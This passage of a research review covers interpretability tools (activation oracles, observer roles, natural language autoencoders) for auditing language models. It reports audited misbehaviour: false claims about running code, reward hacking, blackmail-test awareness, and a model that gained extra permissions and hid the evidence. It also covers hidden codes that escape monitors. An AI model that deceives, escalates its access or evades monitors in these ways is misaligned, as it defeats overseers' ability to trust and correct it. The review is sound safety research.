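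Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact cause, but the training answers are a plausible one. The secret was present throughout training, while the questions were about other things, such as tone, sentiment and nearby tokens. Ignoring a constant signal that never helps with the answer wouldn't lower the oracle's training score. If that is right, an oracle could become unable to detect any persistent trait of its target that the training answers leave out, whether or not people have a word for it. An overseer could guard against this by also using an oracle trained on an earlier version of the target.

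The evidence comes from one base model and five words. When the copies had learned to refuse questions about their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. The 94% also overstates how well oracles work in general, because some of the activations came from hints about the word, and a reader could have guessed "moon" from the text of a hint.

### Training a model to describe its own features

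Oracles answer questions about whole activations, but in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe single directions. They inserted the direction of each SAE latent from Llama 3.1 8B where a word's embedding would normally go, and trained a model to produce the latent's Neuronpedia label. For a direction that activates on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right answer might be "city names".

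The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B and several other models, then tested them on 1,550 new latents. A language model judged how similar each description was to the latent's existing label. The researchers also scored each description by simulation, as the correlation between predicted and real activity. They repeated the simulation test on whole activations, which the models had not seen in training. All scores in the table are out of 100.

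| Source of the description | Similarity to existing label | Predicting a latent's activity | Predicting a whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
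| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Existing label | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The trained copy did more than look up a similar latent, and its descriptions predicted activity slightly better than the labels it had learned from. This is possible because random errors in individual labels can cancel out over many training examples. Neuronpedia's labels are often too broad, as "coding syntax" was for a latent that fired on Dart code. This error is systematic, so it does not cancel out, and a model trained to imitate the labels will probably write descriptions that are too broad as well. The prediction test would hardly detect this, since it also favours broad labels. The similarity test even gives a better description a lower score if it differs from the existing label, and would give no credit for a machine-only synonym.

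In two further tasks, researchers can check the model's answers by experiment, so a badly worded label cannot mislead them. In one, Qwen3-8B learned to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a line such as "Hint: B" were removed. It got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama trained on the same data and 8.9% for Qwen without training. In the other, Qwen predicted the effect of replacing some of its activations and was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. But a model can predict that a hint will change its answer without describing the features responsible.

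### The dispute over privileged access

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that people know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, but others have to infer it. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that models also have privileged access, because a copy of the target model usually explained the target better than other models did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list this among the core hypotheses of interpretability research, alongside superposition.

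Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a similar advantage in explanations from models without special training. They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, heart patients, and asked for a diagnosis and an explanation. Other models then predicted the diagnosis for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The gain was

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

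The gain is the share of errors that explanations correct. For example, raising accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model swerved into the men, so the principle it had cited was far too broad a description of whatever decided its first answer.

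In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), probes were better at predicting whether a model would answer factual questions correctly when they used that model's own activations rather than another model's, at least where the models disagreed. This advantage grew in deeper layers, but the study found none for mathematical reasoning.

The advantage of self-trained explainers may simply come from a shared representational space. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that the more similar two models' activations are, the better one can explain the other. A copy of Llama already uses Llama's directions, whereas Qwen must be trained to interpret them. The results in the table fit this account well. Llama 3 8B, a different model, explains Llama 3.1 8B as well as the target does. First training the 70B model to align its activations with the target's raised its score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Neither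 result would be expected if only the target had the advantage.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions other evidence for privileged access. It reexamines an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. The original labels came from a probe for ethical violations, so a model could predict them by judging the text. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the probe, it defined an arbitrary direction, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. In this experiment, the models could report on a direction only when it followed a human category. An arbitrary direction is probably not a feature the model uses, so a fairer test of nameless features would use directions with a known effect on behaviour.

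Even if shared representations explain the whole advantage, a copy of the target model is still the best starting point for a reader. But an overseer cannot assume that the copy monitors its own states or can detect errors in its descriptions.

### An observer that shares the model's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies self-description to misbehaviour. It adds an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer sees the conversation, shares the assistant's weights and activations, and answers questions about the assistant. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer identified it as false.

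The observer first learned to predict facts about the assistant's next response. It also learned to read a finished response and infer hidden instructions behind it, such as to talk like a pirate. Another language model wrote the questions and answers for this training. In a second stage, the observer estimated how likely a behaviour would be if the prompt were slightly different, and its reward depended on how well the estimate matched the behaviour's actual frequency. The table shows average AUROC on tests of sycophancy, lying, reward hacking (cheating to pass a test) and similar behaviour.

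| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training for the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Observer based on another model, Inkling-Small | 0.684 |
| Observer based on another model, Nemotron 3 Super | 0.647 |

The researchers attribute the gap between the first row and the last two to privileged access. But an outside model with no observer training scored 0.828, so lack of access cannot be the only reason the other observers did badly, and their training may have gone poorly. A fairer estimate of the benefit of privileged access is the difference between 0.907 and 0.828, though part of that may come from the training data. When the models reasoned before answering, the observer did only about as well as a strong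 outside model.

Rewarding the observer for predicting behaviour makes it somewhat less limited by vocabulary, because it can give an accurate probability without having a name for the feature behind the behaviour. The overseer still has to put the question into words, and a word like "sycophancy" may cover several features inside the model.

### Concepts that need several tokens

Some readers can express only part of the existing vocabulary. A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of single tokens, so it can return "black" but not "black hole". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" does not solve this, because "hole black" would have the same sum. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes a two-step method called Concept Lens.

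The method first finds candidate phrases. For a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a lens applied to Llama 3.1 8B ranked "black" eighth. The method gives the model the sentence and one of the highly ranked tokens to complete into a phrase. It then scores each candidate. For "black hole", the model reads a fixed text containing an instruction to remember that concept, followed by the statement that Paris is the capital of France. The method takes the model's activations during the statement about Paris and subtracts their usual average to get a direction for "black hole", which it compares with the original activation. "Black hole" scored highest.

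Gong and colleagues tested five models on 2,400 sentences that alluded to a concept without naming it. One lens ranked the concept among its top ten results in at least one of the layers examined for 36.6% of the sentences, and another did so for 54.5%. An earlier method with a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens. The lenses therefore failed mainly because the right phrase was missing from the candidates.

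The phrases the method returns can also reveal information missing from a model's answer. One model answered "Noor is the youngest" both to a consistent puzzle and to a version with contradictory statements. The method returned "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. Swapping the directions for two concepts moved the models' answers towards the replacement concept, which is evidence that the models use these directions.

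The first step can propose only phrases that the model would write, so it is unlikely to produce "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The second step scores a phrase regardless of how likely the model was to write it. An overseer who suspected that the model had such a feature could therefore supply the phrase and score it directly, though Gong and colleagues measured success only on concepts that already have names.

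## Natural language autoencoders and their use in safety audits

An activation oracle learns from answers chosen in advance, so its training does little to teach it to report anything those answers leave out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that needs no such answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into English text and the text back into an activation, and training rewards text that allows an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic, where the method was developed, has used NLAs to audit several Claude models before release.

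### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, takes a fixed prompt that contains an instruction to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of one token's embedding. It then generates a few short snippets of text. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It takes this text and outputs an estimate of the activation. The design resembles an SAE, with a few sentences of English in place of the list of active latents.

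The two copies train together to reduce the average squared distance between the activation *h* and its reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(text)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several texts for the same activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that gave the smallest error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

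FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. The FVE is 0 if every reconstruction is just the mean, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. For example, if the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8 at the end of training.

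### Why the text stays in English

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can detect a change in what the words mean. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout its text, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. Every reconstruction stays the same, but a person reading the text will mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats.

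A warm start and a penalty during the main training keep the text readable. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and listed the features a language model would most likely use to predict the next token. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's choice of words moves away from what it was after the warm start.

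The verbalizer's vocabulary therefore comes largely from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested the effect of bad guesses by warm-starting one NLA on implausible statements. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normally trained one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reconstruction evidently does little to correct a poor choice of words. An NLA can combine words freely, so it can express far more than a fixed list of labels, but it still has to describe a feature that people have no name for using the vocabulary of its warm start.

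A separate risk is that the text could read like normal English but carry its information in a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did find codes in tests on artificial data built from templates with known facts. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could hardly use. The problem looks smaller in released NLAs. Denamganaï tested one model's reconstructor on text written for another model. It did as well as the original reconstructor on text from Qwen2.5-7B, but worse in one version of the test on text from Gemma 3 12B.

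### What the audits found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English, mentioned vodka, and received a reply in Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the text repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

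They also used the reconstructor to test whether an explanation describes something that affects the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and computed

direction = reconstructor(edited text) − reconstructor(original text).

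Adding this direction to the activation at that one token changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was told to give an odd number in a prompt that also mentioned a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text produced a direction that made odd numbers much more common. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt depended on small details of the wording.

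In another test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence an output, supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool returned its result. References to deception appeared in the NLA's text only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

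Safety testers need to know whether a model suspects that it is in a test, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and mentioned no suspicion, but the NLA's text included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure such suspicion more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the NLA's text for any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for ordinary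 conversations with users.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers tried three things that should change that belief. They compared tests with real use, steered the model with a direction derived from prompts that stated it was being tested, and rewrote test questions to look like messages from real users. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, although several changes after rewriting were within the noise.

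The hardest trial was an auditing game with a known answer. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had been trained on text saying that reward models score such recipes higher. An auditing agent won if it found the motive behind such habits. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit with reward-model bias. Agents with an NLA did not find significantly more of the habits.

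NLAs have since become common in audits before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions two cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs pointed to reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence, and the NLA's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

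Researchers selected most of these cases because the text led to a finding. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs more systematically in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave NLAs the difference between the activations of a model and those of a fine-tuned copy. For most copies that were hiding a secret word, the NLAs' text contained the word. The secret words were ordinary nouns, as in the tests of activation oracles. NLAs did worse than the best existing methods at detecting copies that misbehaved more widely after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as bad medical advice.

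### True themes and false details

All these audits rely on NLA text, which contains many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages and had another model check each claim in the NLA's text about the passage. Claims about the theme were correct more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA's text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most of the false claims were at least related to the passage.

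*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the same pattern in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a language model that read only the NLA's text answered questions about properties of the source, such as its topic, sentiment or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates more than 96% of the time. In one example, the source gives the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The NLA's text discusses somebody's "actual full name" but offers three names, all wrong.

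These reports are therefore reliable at a more general level than their wording. The activation supports a broader category than the word in the text, such as "someone's real name" rather than "Kristopher Ellis." An overseer can often correct for this by replacing the specific term with its general class.

The training method may explain the false details. The verbalizer is rewarded for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, and the name of a Korean king may do this just as well as the phrase "Korean history". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the effect of deleting single claims. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, and deleting false but related claims damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones. The trends were noisy, but they suggest that false details can help convey the correct theme.

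Dingeto tested individual claims more strictly, by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. Of 1,517 specific claims from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% passed. That is a lower bound, because the test detected only 28% of topics that were known to be in the activation. But the reconstruction also stayed accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the text and got much worse when he masked the content words, which again suggests that the score depends mainly on the general subject. Probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general subject, so many of the details may be missing from the activation.

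Longer training does not seem to remove the false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner also found that the share of plausible statements in a normal NLA fell from 21% to 7.6%. The studies used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement, but none of them supports the idea that a better FVE means more accurate text.

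Lek and colleagues identify one reason the loss may fail to reward accurate text. Suppose that an activation of length 1 points left, right, up or down with equal probability. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best guess, also of length 1, still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no statement. "It is left or up" also rules out two directions, but it reduces the error to 0.59. A true and useful category can therefore fail to reduce the error if its members point in opposite directions. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor removes the noise. If the noisy copy could be either left or up, "horizontal" rules out up. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information and limited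 the growth of unsupported claims.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Accurate themes would still not be enough if the text misdescribes what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction cannot rule this out. They imagine an explanation that says a state fires on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to locate the activation. The claim about softening bad news would then affect the score only if it changed the reconstruction, and a false claim that changed it in the same way would score just as well.

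They apply this argument to evaluation awareness. All three of the researchers' checks show that some state of the model differs between tests and real use. The NLA's text describes this state as a belief about being tested. But the checks would give the same results if the state only reflected an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark, since tests are more artificial than real conversations and rewriting them to be realistic makes them less artificial. Steering is the best of the three checks because its direction came from prompts that explicitly mentioned testing, but that direction could also represent other associations of the word "test".

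Some of the published examples support this objection. The excerpts that counted as awareness include "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). These phrases show that the model recognised a type of question. A student practising on old exam papers also recognises the type of question without believing that the exam has begun. Researchers could separate recognition from the belief that a prompt is a test by using obviously artificial prompts that the model has good reason to think are real, and natural ones that it has good reason to think are tests.

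Retrieval results fit the distinction between identifying an activation and describing it. Denamganaï cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The text from Chalnev's system was enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to confirm that the cycle from activation to text and back worked, but not that the descriptions were good.

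Denamganaï then tested directly whether a reader can use NLA text to tell a true account from a false one. For about 95 conversations with each of two models, a language model wrote short true descriptions and then changed one or two claims in each to make up to eight false ones, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model read the NLA's text and chose a description. Its score was the share of false descriptions that ranked below the true one. Since some false descriptions look wrong without any evidence, Denamganaï repeated the test with text from a different conversation and computed

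gain = (score − score with the wrong text) / (1 − score with the wrong text).

For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 with the right text and 0.563 with the wrong text, a gain of only 12%. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was about 25%. Reading the conversation itself gave a gain of 92% to nearly 100%. The Qwen text was much more useful when the false descriptions came from other conversations, and the score rose to 0.857. NLA text is therefore quite good for identifying a conversation but is little help in telling which of several similar accounts of it is true.

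These descriptions concerned only the conversation, which an overseer can usually read anyway. In a second experiment, Denamganaï looked at whether a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation does not reveal. In some cases it had, and in others the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given without it. Probes could partly distinguish the two cases from the activation just before the answer, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87. But none of the 465 texts for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint.

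Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe NLAs as a way to generate hypotheses and do not treat good reconstruction as proof. They supported their main findings with other evidence, such as training data for the language switching, an attribution graph for the rigged tool and steering for the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this but reply that such evidence is easiest to get for ordinary behaviour. When an overseer suspects that a real model has a hidden goal or believes it is being tested, there is no known answer to compare with. The auditing game partly answers this objection, because the hidden motive was known and the NLA helped agents find it. But researchers had planted that motive using documents that described it in plain words, so the game shows less about motives that nobody has described.

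### Auditing tests and proposed remedies

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble an auditor's work, using the language model Qwen3-8B. One measures whether NLAs can recover information that the model has but does not report. They collected texts that do not state the writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA text about its own activations than from the original document. This is good evidence that NLAs can reveal more than a model's answers do, at least for properties with ordinary names.

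In another test, Qwen3-8B invented the results of a broken tool. The NLA's text sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", while similar phrases appeared in only about 1% of the texts for honest transcripts. The test's results varied widely between training runs, so the researchers did not use it to compare versions.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried four changes to the method:

- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, because some information is clearer in earlier layers.
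- It also receives a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens.
- In a short final phase of training, a language model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones.
- The NLA learns to read the average activation over up to 256 tokens, which makes long transcripts cheaper to cover.

The first three changes together improved most of the results, and the final phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate. But when the researchers rewarded accuracy throughout training, the NLA's own text became vague. For an announcement about a university's Korean programme, the standard NLA named two universities, both wrong. The version trained for accuracy throughout described an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university. Bazzani and Mossing count this as a failure because an auditor learns less from it. But NLA text tends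 to be correct at roughly this level of detail, so some of the lost detail had no value to an auditor.

None of the changes improved scores on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probes did find some of this information in a similar test on other models, so the reader may also be failing to extract it. Longer training did not help either. Every score rose in the first 100 steps, but some, including those for historical period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer, later fell while reconstruction kept improving.

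Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the reader. During training, small additional classifiers reward the target model for keeping chosen content easy to read from its activations. On the small language model Pythia-160M, an independent probe could then distinguish true claims about this content from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The probe still scored 0.95 when an adversary edited the text to be false but score higher on reconstruction, whereas a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51. The method requires someone to specify the content in advance, so it cannot help with a concept that nobody has thought of.

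### What an overseer may infer

An overseer who reads a word in an NLA's text does not know the scope of the feature behind it. How much the overseer can conclude from the word depends on how the word's scope compares with the feature's.

If the feature is narrower than the word, an overseer can learn something from its presence but not from its absence. Suppose that the NLA's "evaluation" on SWE-bench Verified comes from a feature for that benchmark's format. The overseer may infer that the model recognised this kind of task, but not that it recognises tests in general. If the feature is inactive during the blackmail scenario, the overseer can't tell from that whether the model suspects a test there.

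A feature can also be broader than the reported word. In the rigged tool case, the NLA's text gave the model's earlier answer as 491, while the attribution graph showed features for numbers ending in 91. Those features would fit 391 equally well. The exact number was right, since the model went on to report 491, but the overseer could infer only the last two digits from these features. As with the Korean chronicle, the safe inference is the broader class.

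When a feature and a word each cover cases the other does not, treating them as equivalent can produce both false positives and false negatives. A feature for artificial prompts would fire on many tests, but also on homework questions and contrived stories from real users, and it would miss a realistic test. If "evaluation awareness" readings come from such a feature, a positive reading does not show that the model believes it is in a test, and a lower reading after a prompt becomes more realistic does not show that the model has stopped suspecting one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

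When no word fits a feature, the verbalizer can only write the nearest familiar words or leave the feature out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the case of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. An overseer auditing for such a trigger may treat unusual text as a sign that the activation is unusual. The text doesn't indicate which inputs would set off the behaviour, so the overseer can only find out by testing new inputs.

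In all four cases, an NLA's failure to mention something is only weak evidence that it is absent. The text is short, and training favours whatever helps most with reconstruction, which need not be what matters for safety. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. The choice of layer also matters. In the auditing game, an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned the model's individual biases but never reward models. The choice of token matters too, because the NLA generates roughly 500 tokens for each activation and auditors can seldom cover a whole transcript. In the blackmail test, the measure detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, partly because few of the 50 random tokens came from the relevant passage. However, the NLA's text for tokens right next to the open statement also showed no sign of awareness.

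The auditing game gives a rough idea of how little an audit that finds nothing should reduce suspicion. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an audit would find the motive 15% of the time if it exists and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90), or about 8.6%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, and checking claims about the input against the transcript. Recurring claims were more often true in their tests, though a consistent mistake would recur too. For claims about what the model is doing, they recommend a second method, such as steering, attribution graphs or a search of the training data. An overseer who can collect labelled examples can also use a probe. The probe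 found the effect of the hints when the text did not mention them.

Šekrst and Geld also recommend that NLA reports list the words that identify an activation separately from claims about its purpose. An auditor could then edit a claim about purpose and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld would require stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. A known error rate may be enough for deciding where to look next, but a claim about a model's purpose should pass a test like this before it goes into the audit record.
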